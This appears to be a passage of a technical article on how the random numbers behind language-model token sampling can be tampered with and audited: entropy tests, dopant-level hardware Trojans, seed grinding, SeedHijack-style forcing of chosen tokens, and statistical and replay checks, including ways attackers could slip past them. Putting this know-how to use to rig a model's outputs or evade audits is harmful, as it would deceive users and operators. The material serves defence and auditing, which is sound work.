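The source keeps supplying output while the continuous tests collect evidence. A language-model server may read its seed only once, so if an alarm goes off a minute later, the bad bits are already in the generator and every later draw depends on them. The server should then get a new seed from another source, and the operator should treat earlier answers as potentially predictable. NIST also requires a start-up test, which applies the continuous tests to at least 1,024 samples before the source supplies any output.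 With the cutoff of 589, the start-up test would catch a stuck source every time but a 55/45 bias only about 3 percent of the time.

Some sources look random while they run but produce nearly the same bits every time they start, which is dangerous for a program that reads its seed at start-up. Testing laboratories check for this before they approve a source. They restart it 1,000 times, record 1,000 samples each time and put the results in a table with one row per restart. Each row may look random even if the first column is almost all 1s. The laboratory therefore estimates the entropy along the rows and down the columns, and rejects the source if either estimate is less than half the original estimate.

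### Why the tests must read raw noise

Since raw noise is usually biased, most chips pass it through a conditioning component, such as a hash function or a cipher, that concentrates many weak bits into fewer strong ones. Conditioning also hides failures. For example, if the noise source is stuck at 0, it may supply an all-zero key to a cipher that then encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The output looks random and passes both continuous tests, but anyone can compute it.

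A dead source is easier to detect when the conditioner hashes each block separately, because identical input blocks give the same 256 bits every time. But about 99 percent of these repeating outputs would still pass the two tests, because a typical hash contains about as many 0s as 1s. Detecting the failure would require checking for repeated blocks. Markettos and Moore likewise note that a generator without entropy produces the repeating sequence of its conditioning function.

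NIST therefore requires the health tests to read the samples before conditioning. It advises against using standard randomness test suites here, because they test for unbiased, independent bits and nearly always reject healthy raw noise. It also lets manufacturers disable access to the raw samples once a laboratory has tested the source. An operator may then have no way to test the noise independently and have to rely on the chip's own health tests.

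### Altered chips

A test on raw noise can't detect a fault in a later stage of the generator. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how a dishonest chip factory could exploit this in a circuit based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In this design, a health test monitors the noise source, a conditioner turns the noise into seeds, and a cipher expands the seeds into the output. The cipher has two 128-bit registers, a key K and a counter c, and each output is c encrypted with K.

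Factories add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. By changing the dopants in a few transistors, Becker and colleagues could make a circuit element always produce the same value. They proposed fixing every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows. The attacker could then find the generator's state and predict its output by trying only 2^n possibilities. At n = 32, the output still passed NIST's statistical test suite. The health test would not detect the change because the noise source was untouched.

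The circuit also tests itself each time it powers up. It runs on a fixed input and compares a checksum of the resulting 512 bits with a stored value. Because many outputs share the same checksum, the attacker can choose constants that produce the expected checksum. A test that compared all 512 bits would be much harder for the attacker to pass.

Inspecting the chip under a microscope may not help either. Becker and colleagues explain in their extended paper (2014) that inspectors compare the wiring with the original design, but the altered chip has the same wiring, and dopants are hard to see. They also cite earlier work in which a factory changes the dopants to make a chip age faster. That attack is less useful because nobody can predict exactly when the chip will fail.

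In 2013, Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware Trojan outside academic research. They thought an attacker's main practical obstacle would probably be understanding the chip's design and test procedure. An altered chip is therefore a less likely threat to a language-model server than a malicious software package, but neither a health test nor software attestation would reveal it.

### Mixing several sources

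An operator can rely less on any one source by combining several. The simplest method is XOR, which outputs 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. If one bit is perfectly random and independent of the other, the result is perfectly random, whatever the other bit is. XOR also reduces bias. If two independent sources each produce 55 percent 1s, their combined output has 49.5 percent 1s.

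The sources have to be independent for this to work. One signal on the power supply can lock many ring oscillators at once, so fifty rings may fail together. NIST counts several copies of the same noise source as a single source. It lets manufacturers add the output of other kinds of source to the main one before conditioning, but doesn't count the extra entropy because dependencies between the sources are hard to estimate. A server would benefit more from combining a processor's generator with a separate device that works on a different physical principle than from adding copies of the same source.

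Mixing entropy sources becomes dangerous if a hostile source can read the others' outputs before it contributes. Suppose the sources are combined with XOR, an honest source has produced x, and an attacker who controls another source wants the mixture to equal t. The attacker supplies x XOR t, which makes the result t whatever x is, so the honest source adds no entropy.

Hashing the contributions together limits a device's control over the seed. The device can't work backwards from a chosen seed, but it can try different contributions and keep one that produces a useful seed. Forcing k bits takes about 2^k attempts, so a device could force 20 bits in about a million attempts but could never force all 256. A few bits may be enough to manipulate a token sampler. If the device has access to the next-token probabilities, it can find a seed that selects "roof" in about 20 attempts. This is seed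 grinding inside the machine, and the device can repeat it whenever the generator collects fresh entropy.

The remedy, as in joint coin-flipping, is for every source to fix its contribution before it can learn the others. A server can collect from the least trusted device first and block that device from reading the memory that holds the other sources' values. If several devices are suspect, each can commit to its value with a hash before any of them reveals one.

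### The current standards

SP 800-90B is still the 2018 edition. NIST (2025) lists two numerical errors in it, and neither affects the health tests. On 25 September 2025, NIST completed the series with SP 800-90C, NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions*, which explains how to combine an entropy source with a cryptographic generator. It defines four constructions:

| Construction | Where its entropy comes from |
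|---|---|
| RBG1 | another generator, outside the device, seeds it once |
| RBG2 | its own source, on demand |
| RBG3 | its own source, continuously, so that the output has full entropy |
| RBGC | other generators of the same type, in a chain on the same computer |

RBG1 gets no fresh entropy after it starts, so a poor initial seed permanently weakens its output. RBG3 gives the strongest guarantee but can't supply random numbers faster than its source produces entropy. Manufacturers have started to apply for certification under the new rules. An ICCC conference talk on 30 September 2026, *ESV, 90C AND CC*, was billed as covering requirements "based on actual submissions".

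Germany's standard is AIS 20/31, from the federal cybersecurity agency BSI. According to BSI's page for version 3.0, the agency published it on 17 September 2024, and manufacturers have been able to use it for certification since then. The accompanying evaluation method was unfinished when BSI last described its status in *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*. Schindler writes in *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing* that manufacturers can now make claims about min-entropy, and that in class PTG.3 they can guarantee between 0.98 and almost 1 bit of it per output bit. In January 2026, NIST and BSI published a comparison of the US and German standards by Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026), partly to reduce inconsistencies between them.

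A certificate under these standards covers the generator. The software that turns its output into draws can add errors of its own.

### Bias from rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so software often makes a uniform draw by dividing a random 24-bit integer by 2^24. The possible draws are then about 0.00000006 apart. This spacing affects very rare tokens but makes no practical difference to the toy model.

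Under inverse-transform sampling, a token with a probability of one in 100 million has a slice about a sixth as wide as the gap between adjacent possible draws. Five times out of six, no possible draw falls in the slice, so the token can never appear. Otherwise one does, and the token appears six times as often as it should. This limited precision caused the two failures in You and colleagues' attack.

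The four newer models in that experiment ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. If a sampler also rounded its draws to this format, the possible draws above 0.5 would be 1/256 apart, and the errors would affect much more common tokens. A token with the slice from 0.990 to 0.991 would never appear, and one with the slice from 0.992 to 0.993 would appear about four times as often as it should.

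With Gumbel-max sampling, rounding limits how large the noise can be. A rare token needs a very large noise value to be chosen, and g = −ln(−ln u) is largest when u is just below 1. If u is a multiple of 2^−24, the noise can't exceed 16.6. A token with a probability of one in 100 million is then chosen about 65 times less often than it should be. This error makes all rare tokens appear too seldom, whereas rounding in inverse-transform sampling makes some too common and others impossible.

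If u has only 8 binary digits, the maximum noise value falls to 5.5, and a token less than about 1/1,400 as likely as the most likely token can never be selected. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 500 would share that maximum at every step. Equally likely tokens among them would tie, and a program that breaks ties by picking the first in the list would favour low-numbered tokens.

A mistake at the edge of the range can do more damage. If the code allows u to equal 1, a token that draws this value gets infinite noise and is selected however improbable it is. With 24-bit draws and 128,000 tokens, this would happen about once every 131 steps and put an arbitrary token into the text.

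Health tests can't find these errors because the random bits are fine. Counting tokens in the output is slow, because a token with a probability of one in 100 million would have to be missing from about 300 million samples before its absence was good evidence of an error. A known-answer test can find them faster if it includes the largest and smallest values that the random number function can return.

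### A quantum generator as a defence

You et al. propose a hardware defence against SeedHijack, their attack that sets the random draws used to sample tokens. They replaced the pseudorandom generator with a plug-in card that measures quantum fluctuations of light. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials with the pseudorandom generator and in none of 100 with the card. The paper describes the defence as secure against any attacker because quantum measurements are unpredictable even to someone with unlimited computing power.

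The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. The protected sampler no longer got its numbers from the function that SeedHijack takes over, and the paper describes no attempt to adapt the attack. An attacker could probably adapt it by taking over the function that reads the card's numbers. You et al. use this same argument to dismiss cryptographic generators. They say the card is different because it is a separate device, and tampering with it requires access to the hardware or its driver. But an attacker who can change its numbers on the way to the sampler doesn't need to tamper with the card.

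The sampler reads its random values from a file rather than directly from the card. A program fills this 400 MB file with 50 million values in advance, and the sampler uses one per token. Anyone who can copy the file can learn the next 50 million draws, and anyone who can edit it can set them. The paper's security proof assumes that everything the attacker knows was fixed before the quantum measurement. Storing the results breaks this assumption because an attacker can read them after the measurement but before the sampler uses them.

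The file also introduces a risk of repetition. When the sampler reaches the end of the file, it starts again from the beginning while another program refills it. If the refilling fails or falls behind, the sampler will presumably reuse old draws. The operator could prevent this by making the sampler wait for new values.

Even a perfect quantum source wouldn't reduce the attacker's success rate as far as the paper suggests. The paper puts the rate at about 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, but its own proof gives the probability that the model assigns to the target token. If the model assigns "mat" a probability of 55 percent, an attacker who wants "mat" will still get it 55 percent of the time. With no successes in 100 trials, the true rate could also be as high as 3 percent.

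The evidence for the quality of the card's numbers is also limited. You et al. sorted a million values into 100 bins and found no deviation from an even spread, with a p-value above 0.99. A fair source gives a result that even only one time in a hundred, so this is slightly suspicious. They also suggest running a statistical test suite continuously on the card's output. But the card processes its raw signal to remove patterns before releasing it, and processed output can pass such tests even when the source has failed. NIST's health tests would have to run on the raw signal.

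The defence raised the median time per token by only 0.6 percent, from 12.58 to 12.65 milliseconds. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest twentieth of tokens exceeded, rose by 59.4 percent to 21.30 milliseconds. You et al. attribute this larger increase to occasional delays in fetching the file from disk. They expect that keeping the file in memory would remove the delays, but they don't report testing this.

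Whether the card can supply enough random numbers depends on the sampler. It produces 600 million bits per second, or about 9.4 million 64-bit values, which is ample for inverse-transform sampling. But with Gumbel-max and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the card could support only 73 tokens per second across all of a server's users, and the 400 MB file would run out after 390 tokens.

Using the card to seed a cryptographic generator would solve the supply problem. The card can generate a 256-bit seed in less than a microsecond, and the generator can produce as many values from it as Gumbel-max requires. The draws would be secure only against attackers with realistic computing power, and the operator would still have to protect the code between the card and the sampler.

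## Can statistical tests on the numbers or the text reveal tampering?

A statistical test can reveal tampering that changes how often particular numbers or tokens appear, but not what an attacker knows. The amount of data it needs depends mostly on whether the tester can see the random bits, the tokens together with the model's probabilities, or only the finished answers.

### Tests on the numbers

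SP 800-22, NIST's best-known collection of tests for random bits, has fifteen tests. The frequency test counts the 1s, which should number 500,000, give or take 500, in a million fair bits. The runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same bit, so it detects a source that alternates between 0 and 1, which would pass the frequency test. Other tests check for repeated patterns, periodic signals or sequences that a short linear formula could reproduce.

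Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a perfect source would produce a result at least as irregular. A stream of bits fails if its p-value is below 0.01, so even a perfect source fails each test one time in a hundred. Testers therefore test many streams, and NIST recommends that at least 980 out of 1,000 should pass.

None of these calculations involves the seed, so a cryptographic generator passes as often with the seed 42 as with a secret one. The altered chip that Becker and colleagues designed passed the suite for the same reason. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) warns that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use, and that testing is no substitute for cryptanalysis.

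Many people have used the suite to certify generators anyway. NIST (2022) decided to revise it, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST's web page *Random Bit Generation* (2016), last updated in April 2026, still lists the revision as planned, and NIST still offers the April 2010 edition for download. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, found imprecise constants and wrong worked examples in that edition, and bugs in the official software.

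### An attack that falsified safety certificates

The clearest precedent for tampering with a machine-learning system's random numbers comes from image recognition. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, which the USENIX Security conference published in 2024, attacked a method called randomised smoothing. This method estimates how much someone would have to alter an image to change a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to thousands of copies of the image, classifies each copy, and measures how often the most common answer appears. If that answer has a share p_A and all the others together have the rest, the image gets a certified radius of

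R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No alteration smaller than R should change the answer. With σ = 0.25, a share of 84 percent gives a radius of 0.25 and a share of 98 percent gives about 0.5.

The formula is valid only if the noise follows a normal distribution. NumPy makes each normally distributed value from a 64-bit integer, and one of the bits sets the value's sign. Dahiya and colleagues altered NumPy's PCG64 generator to change this bit and make negative values positive. A parameter β controlled how many negative values it changed, from all of them at β = 0 to fewer at higher settings.

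They certified 500 images at each setting, with 10,000 noise samples per image. They also ran the NIST suite on 1,000 streams of a million bits and checked 5,000 noise values with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how closely data follow a normal distribution.

| β | Largest increase in a certified radius | Images whose radius more than doubled | Streams passing the frequency test, out of 1,000 | Shapiro-Wilk p-value |
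|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 times | 18% | 0 | 3 × 10^−44 |
| 1 | 36 times | 13% | 0 | 6 × 10^−20 |
| 2 | 27 times | 8% | 3 | 1 × 10^−15 |
| 4 | 18 times | 5% | 299 | 2 × 10^−6 |

The paper's headline figure of 81 comes from the crudest version, which the frequency test detected every time. The figure is for a single image, probably one whose true radius was close to zero, so even a modest radius would look enormous by comparison. The version that was hardest to detect still more than doubled the radius of one image in twenty.

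NIST's tests fail to detect the attack only in short streams, although Dahiya and colleagues state that they fail in general. For β = 4, the pass rate fell noticeably only above 100,000 bits, while NIST's minimum for the frequency test is 100 bits. At a million bits, 70 percent of the streams failed.

The frequency test needed so much data because it counts all the bits together, which dilutes the change. A pass rate of 299 in 1,000 is about what one would expect if the generator changed a fifth of the negative values, or one bit in 640. At that rate, the frequency test would need about 1.5 million bits to detect the change nine times out of ten. A test of the sign bit alone would need about 370 numbers, or 24,000 bits.

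The Shapiro-Wilk test, applied to the noise itself, detected all four versions in the table with only 5,000 values. It missed another attack, which moved some values closer to zero and increased radii by up to six times. The p-value for that attack was 0.045, above the usual threshold of 0.01, but 69 percent of its million-bit streams failed the frequency test.

Two of the paper's claims about unaltered generators show how easily people misread the suite's results. Dahiya and colleagues call PCG64 a NIST-certified, cryptographically secure generator. It passed their tests, but Bouillaguet and colleagues had recovered its seeds in 2020. Dahiya and colleagues also report that the Mersenne Twister failed the frequency test in all 1,000 streams, and they treat this as good news because nobody should use that generator for security. But such an obvious excess of 0s or 1s would ruin ordinary simulations,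 so the more likely cause is a formatting error, such as padding 32-bit outputs with zeros to make 64-bit numbers.

### The surprisal test

For a token sampler, the equivalent of checking the noise is checking the tokens against the probabilities the model gave them. An operator can record these probabilities during generation or recompute them later by running a trusted copy of the model over the finished text.

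At each step, the expected surprisal is the token entropy. The test compares it with the surprisal of the token that appeared:

1. At each position t, compute the probabilities p_i after applying the temperature and filters.
2. Compute the observed surprisal, s_t = −log2 p(chosen token), and the expected surprisal, H_t = −Σ p_i log2 p_i.
3. Compute the variance of the surprisal, V_t = Σ p_i (log2 p_i)² − H_t².
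4. Add up the differences and standardise the sum:

Z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ V_t)

The test remains valid even though each token affects the probabilities of the next, because an honest sampler makes the expected difference at each step zero whatever text came before. The differences are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, so Z is close to standard normal for a long text. For short texts, an operator should set the threshold from honest samples instead, because a few improbable tokens can make Z large by chance.

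Suppose an attacker sets the draws to force ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.001. This does not change the logits, but with random draws the model would write those ten tokens with probability 10^−30, a surprisal of about 100 bits.

An honest 300-token story at the toy model's 1.6 bits per token typically has a probability of about 2^−480, so a tiny probability isn't suspicious in itself. The forced passage stands out because its ten tokens contribute about 100 bits, when about 16 would be expected. The passage's probability of 10^−30 somewhat overstates the evidence, since an honest sampler could have produced many other equally improbable strings. If all the tokens with a probability of 0.001 or less together make up 2 percent of the distribution, ten of them in a row would occur by chance about once in 10^17 attempts.

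Tampering with a fixed number of tokens is harder to detect in a longer text. In the toy model, surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits per token. If the rest of a 300-token answer varies by this much, the ten forced tokens raise Z to about 5.1, which an honest sampler would exceed about once in 5 million answers. In a 3,000-token answer, they raise Z to only 1.6, which is too small to stand out. The operator should therefore also compute Z over short, overlapping windows, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of windows.

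The test can detect bugs as well as attacks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. It went unnoticed for weeks. If a similar bug made "mat" impossible at every step of the toy model, average surprisal would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 bits. The test would need about 36 tokens to detect this with 90 percent probability and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, or about 400,000 tokens if the bug affected one step in a hundred.

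The surprisal test misses any tampering that leaves the total surprisal unchanged. Suppose a model screening loan applications gives "approve" and "reject" a probability of 50 percent each. Both have a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, so an attacker can choose "approve" every time without affecting Z. Someone serving a different model can also adjust the temperature until the average surprisal looks right (see the next section).

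### The uniformity test

A second test looks at where each token lies along the interval from 0 to 1, and so distinguishes "approve" from "reject". Under inverse-transform sampling, the chosen token k occupies the slice from C_(k−1) to C_k, which has width p_k. If the operator has logged the draws, they can test those directly. Otherwise the token shows only that the draw fell somewhere in its slice. The tester fills in the missing detail with a random number w of their own, uniform between 0 and 1:

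v = C_(k−1) + w p_k

If the toy model writes "sofa", for example, v is a random point between 0.55 and 0.80.

Under honest sampling, v is uniform over the whole interval. For a piece of length d inside token k's slice, the sampler picks token k with probability p_k, and v then lands in the piece with probability d / p_k. The product is d, whichever slice the piece is in. This holds at every step whatever text came before, so the points are also independent.

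In the loan example, an attacker who always approves puts every point in the lower half of the interval. Without tampering, the chance of this happening in 20 decisions is about one in a million.

Smaller effects need more data. A uniform variable has a variance of 1/12, so the average of n points has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n). To raise a false alarm only once in a million tests, the tester has to set the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above one half. To detect a real shift 90 percent of the time, the shifted average has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. A shift of δ therefore requires

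δ √(12n) = 4.75 + 1.28, or n ≈ 3 / δ²

A shift of 0.1 in the average takes about 300 tokens to detect, a shift of 0.01 takes 30,000, and a shift of 0.001 takes 3 million.

These figures apply to the points that the tester sees. The entropy source from the previous section that produced 55 percent 1s would raise the average draw to 0.55, and an operator with logged draws could detect this in about 1,200 tokens. Without the draws, the random number w weakens the evidence. In the toy model, the average of v rises to only 0.539, and the test needs about 2,000 tokens. When the model is almost certain of the next token, that token's slice covers nearly the whole interval, and v consists almost entirely of the tester's own randomness. The tester needs less data if they leave out such steps, as long as they decide which to leave out based on the probabilities and not on the token that appeared.

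Checking only the average misses some patterns. If an attacker used only draws near 0 and near 1, in equal numbers, the average would still be one half, but a test of the whole distribution would catch this. Correlations between successive draws can reveal a generator that repeats itself.

The test may miss an attacker who favours words scattered throughout the vocabulary, as You and colleagues did with financial terms. Those words' slices lie all along the interval, so the extra points can roughly balance out. A tester who suspects financial terms can put them first in the order before calculating the slices. Without tampering, the points should be uniform in any order the tester chooses before seeing the text. For the same reason, the test also works on text from a Gumbel-max sampler, though it then checks only whether the tokens appear with the right probabilities and reveals little about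 the noise values that selected them.

Small errors in the recomputed probabilities limit how small an effect either test can detect. Different processors round numbers differently, so the probabilities from the trusted machine won't exactly match those from the server. With millions of tokens, this difference could cause a false alarm, so an operator should first measure the difference on answers from a server they trust.

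Neither test can detect someone who merely knows the seed, or a sampler that gets its draws from a secret pseudorandom function, because no efficient test can distinguish those draws from honest ones. Grinding for a single favourable decision also goes undetected, because one approval with a probability of 1 percent is not unusual among thousands of ordinary tokens.

### Testing a provider from outside

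A customer who uses a model through a provider's interface usually sees only text. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy and check whether it produces the same distribution of answers as the provider's model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by comparing answers to the same prompt, position by position. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

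average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution and larger if they don't. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with two groups that both come from the reference model.

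The researchers asked five models to continue Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each and up to 50 tokens per answer. They compared the original models with compressed versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save money, and with watermarked versions that used a green list. The median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A customer wanting the one-in-a-million rate used above would need considerably more answers.

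In summer 2024, researchers used a statistical test to check 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at no more than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 services, including all of Perplexity's, differed from those of the published weights. Compression, a different temperature or a hidden instruction would also change the distribution of outputs, so these results don't show that anyone had tampered with the random numbers.

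The test was weak at detecting 16-bit weights, which differ only slightly from the 32-bit originals. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a more fundamental limitation, which is that the test's similarity measure cannot distinguish some distributions that differ. It compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the unaltered model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and an altered one writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each word appears half the time at each position in both cases, so the test could not detect the change with any number of samples.

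#### Ranking each answer

A provider might notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times and give that customer the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the provider only once. For each prompt, they also draw 100 answers from the reference model. They score every answer, including the provider's, by how highly the reference model ranked each of its tokens, then find where the provider's score falls among the other 100, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, these positions are uniform between 0 and 1 across prompts. This applies the idea of the uniformity test to whole answers instead of single tokens.

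Zhu and colleagues imitated a provider that cheats only some of the time by sending a share of requests, varied from none to all, to a compressed model. They measured statistical power at each share and averaged the results. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5 percent of the time would score 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit version, rank test | 4-bit version, MMD | 8-bit version, rank test | 8-bit version, MMD |
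|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both tests used 100 requests to the provider, and neither reliably detected 8-bit compression. The MMD test seems to do slightly better on the 8-bit Llama, but it also flagged the genuine Llama 14 percent of the time when it ran on a different type of GPU, so the score of 0.16 is weak evidence that the test detects compression. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

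A harmless formatting difference can cause a test to flag a service. The MMD test flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's commercial service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21 percent. The rank test had flagged the service's Mistral model 19 percent of the time.

The rank test reduces each answer to one number, so it misses changes that don't change the distribution of scores. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test it against a provider who knows the method and sends the substitute model only prompts that don't look like tests. Because the rank test sends each prompt once, it could also miss a server that restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every request, since each answer could look typical for its own prompt. The MMD test would detect this because the ten answers to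 one prompt would be identical.

#### Looking for reused randomness

Repeated answers are the basis of one of the tests in Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. They studied a type of watermark that stores a fixed, secret list of random values and starts reading it at a random position for each answer. Every single answer has the correct distribution. But with K starting positions, the sampler can give at most K different answers to the same prompt, and n requests produce on average

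K (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n)

different ones. With 256 positions, 100 requests should give about 83 different answers. An honest model asked to continue "This is the story of" should give 100, provided that the answers are long enough. At the toy model's probabilities, two honest 50-token answers would match about once in 3 × 10^20 attempts.

The same count would expose a server with too few seeds, and it doesn't require the server's logs. If the server chooses a seed independently for each request from at most about 217,000 possible seeds, a thousand answers have at least a 90 percent chance of containing a repeat. For 32-bit seeds, the birthday formula gives about 77,000 answers for an even chance. A repeat doesn't prove that the seeds are bad, because a provider may reuse stored answers. Gao and colleagues found that Fireworks AI had disclosed sometimes doing this for similar prompts.

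Gloaguen and colleagues use a different test for green-list watermarks, which favour certain tokens depending on the few tokens just before them. They ask the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. The unfinished sentence is a phrase such as "I bought" followed by a digit repeated several times. They vary the phrase and the digit, and estimate how often the model picks a particular fruit. Under an honest sampler, the choice may depend somewhat on the phrase, but it shouldn't depend strongly and consistently on the digit. With a watermark, changing the digit changes which fruits the watermark favours. They then shuffle the results at random many times to see how often such a strong dependence on the digit would arise by chance.

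Their third test targets watermarks that record recent contexts and turn off when a context repeats. They prompt the model to choose between two fruits, both when such a watermark would be active and when it would be off, and compare the results. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the three tests easily detected seven watermark variants on five open models. They also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

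Each test relies on a particular kind of reuse. The first fails if the list of random values is too long for the available requests to reveal repeats. The second fails if the watermark depends on more preceding tokens than the repeated digits cover. Neither test can detect the watermark by Christ and colleagues, because it almost never uses the same input twice.

#### Tool choices

A more recent test examines which tools an AI agent chooses, such as a search engine or a payment service. An attacker may care more about that choice than about the wording of an answer. *AgentProv* (2026) describes sending a provider a fixed set of prompt templates and recording which option the agent picks for each. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between how often the agent picks each option and how often the reference model does. Because the number of options is finite, enough samples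 will reveal any difference in these frequencies, which isn't true of the position-by-position comparison of texts.

Detecting a small bias can take many requests. If an attacker raised the probability of one option from 50 to 55 percent, a customer who knew the reference frequency exactly would need about 3,600 requests using the same prompt template to detect the change with 90 percent power and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The test would miss tampering that affects only the wording of answers, or only prompts outside the tested templates.

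All of these outside tests can detect tampering only if the customer's own requests receive the tampered numbers. If an attacker interferes with one request in 10,000, chosen at random, a customer who sends 100 has only a 1 percent chance of receiving an altered answer. An attacker who targets a particular person can leave everyone else's answers unchanged. Even an altered answer may look like an ordinary sample, because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fixing the seed removes almost all of this variation, so a tester can check whether each token is the one the server should have produced.

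## Can a second machine check each token by replaying the draw?

An operator who logs the seed of each request can have a trusted machine recompute the tokens the sampler should have chosen and compare them with the ones the user received. If the generator instead computes its draws from an attacker's secret key, many of the tokens won't match, so this replay check can expose tampering that no test of the text can detect.

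### How the replay works

1. For each request, the operator logs the prompt, the answer, the settings, the seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. A trusted machine runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position.
3. At each position, the machine regenerates the draw from the seed and applies the same sampler to the probabilities.
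4. It compares the resulting token with the one in the answer.

The trusted machine uses the logged answer as context so that it can check each token separately. If it wrote its own answer, a single early difference would change the context for every later token, and the two texts would soon have little in common. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a model also often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

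The inference server shouldn't write the log, because an attacker who controlled it could log the correct answer and send the user a different one. Rinberg and colleagues assign logging to the separate server that passes messages between users and the model, and they make the log append-only.

The trusted machine also has to use up random numbers exactly as the server did. Rinberg and colleagues warn that Ollama, like llama.cpp, skips the draw when top-p leaves only one token. If the trusted machine draws a number anyway, all its later draws will use different numbers from the server's. Computing each draw from the seed and the token's position avoids this problem.

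A second machine can't replay the draws from a seed if a physical source supplies each one directly, as in the quantum defence that You et al. propose. The operator could log the draws instead, but a log wouldn't expose an attacker who sets them. Replay still works if the operator uses the physical source only to choose the seed.

### Why honest runs differ

The two machines should agree on every token, but their probabilities differ slightly because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

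A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. The GPU routines that do this, called kernels, split long sums into parts, and the number of parts can depend on the batch size, which is how many requests the GPU is processing together. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from the code for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. A user's probabilities can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may be placed in a different batch each time.

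Changing the GPU type, the software version or how the model is split across GPUs can also change the order of the additions. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, are especially sensitive because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so other users' requests can affect which experts process a token.

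These differences change a token only when the choice between two tokens was very close. In the toy model, a draw of 0.5499 selects "mat", whose slice ends at 0.55. If the trusted machine computes a probability of 0.5498 for "mat", the same draw selects "sofa". Such cases are rare at any one position, but a whole answer often contains one. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab that ran a large Qwen model 1,000 times on the same input, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

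### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. If the trusted machine has the same hardware and software as the server, the operator can then require an exact match.

As of November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes this option as a beta feature. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on several dozen models and warn that it may reduce performance.

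*LLM-42* (January 2026) reports a case in which a single request that needed repeatable results forced its entire batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. It suggests that this slowdown may be why operators have mostly confined the technique to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method that slows the server less. It keeps most of the ordinary kernels and pads every batch to the same size while the model is generating text, because most of those kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of fixed shape. The padding presumably wastes some computation when the server has few requests.

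Even with batch-invariant kernels, a mismatch may not be tampering. The server generated the answer one token at a time, while the trusted machine processes it all at once, so the kernels have to give identical results in both modes. vLLM apparently tests for this, because its documentation mentions one model exempted from a "decode-vs-prefill test". Hardware can also matter. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's blog post, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs with batch invariance switched on but passed on other hardware.

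### Scoring a mismatch

When exact agreement isn't possible, the operator needs to know whether a mismatch was a near-tie or a token that the draw could never have selected. Karvonen and colleagues measure this with a score called Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". Their main version is for Gumbel-max sampling. The trusted machine regenerates the noise g_i and recomputes each token's total from its logit l_i and the temperature T:

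z_i = l_i + T g_i

The token with the largest total is the one the server should have written. The score is that total minus the total of the token the server did write, so it is zero when the two agree. Suppose there are three candidates and T = 1:

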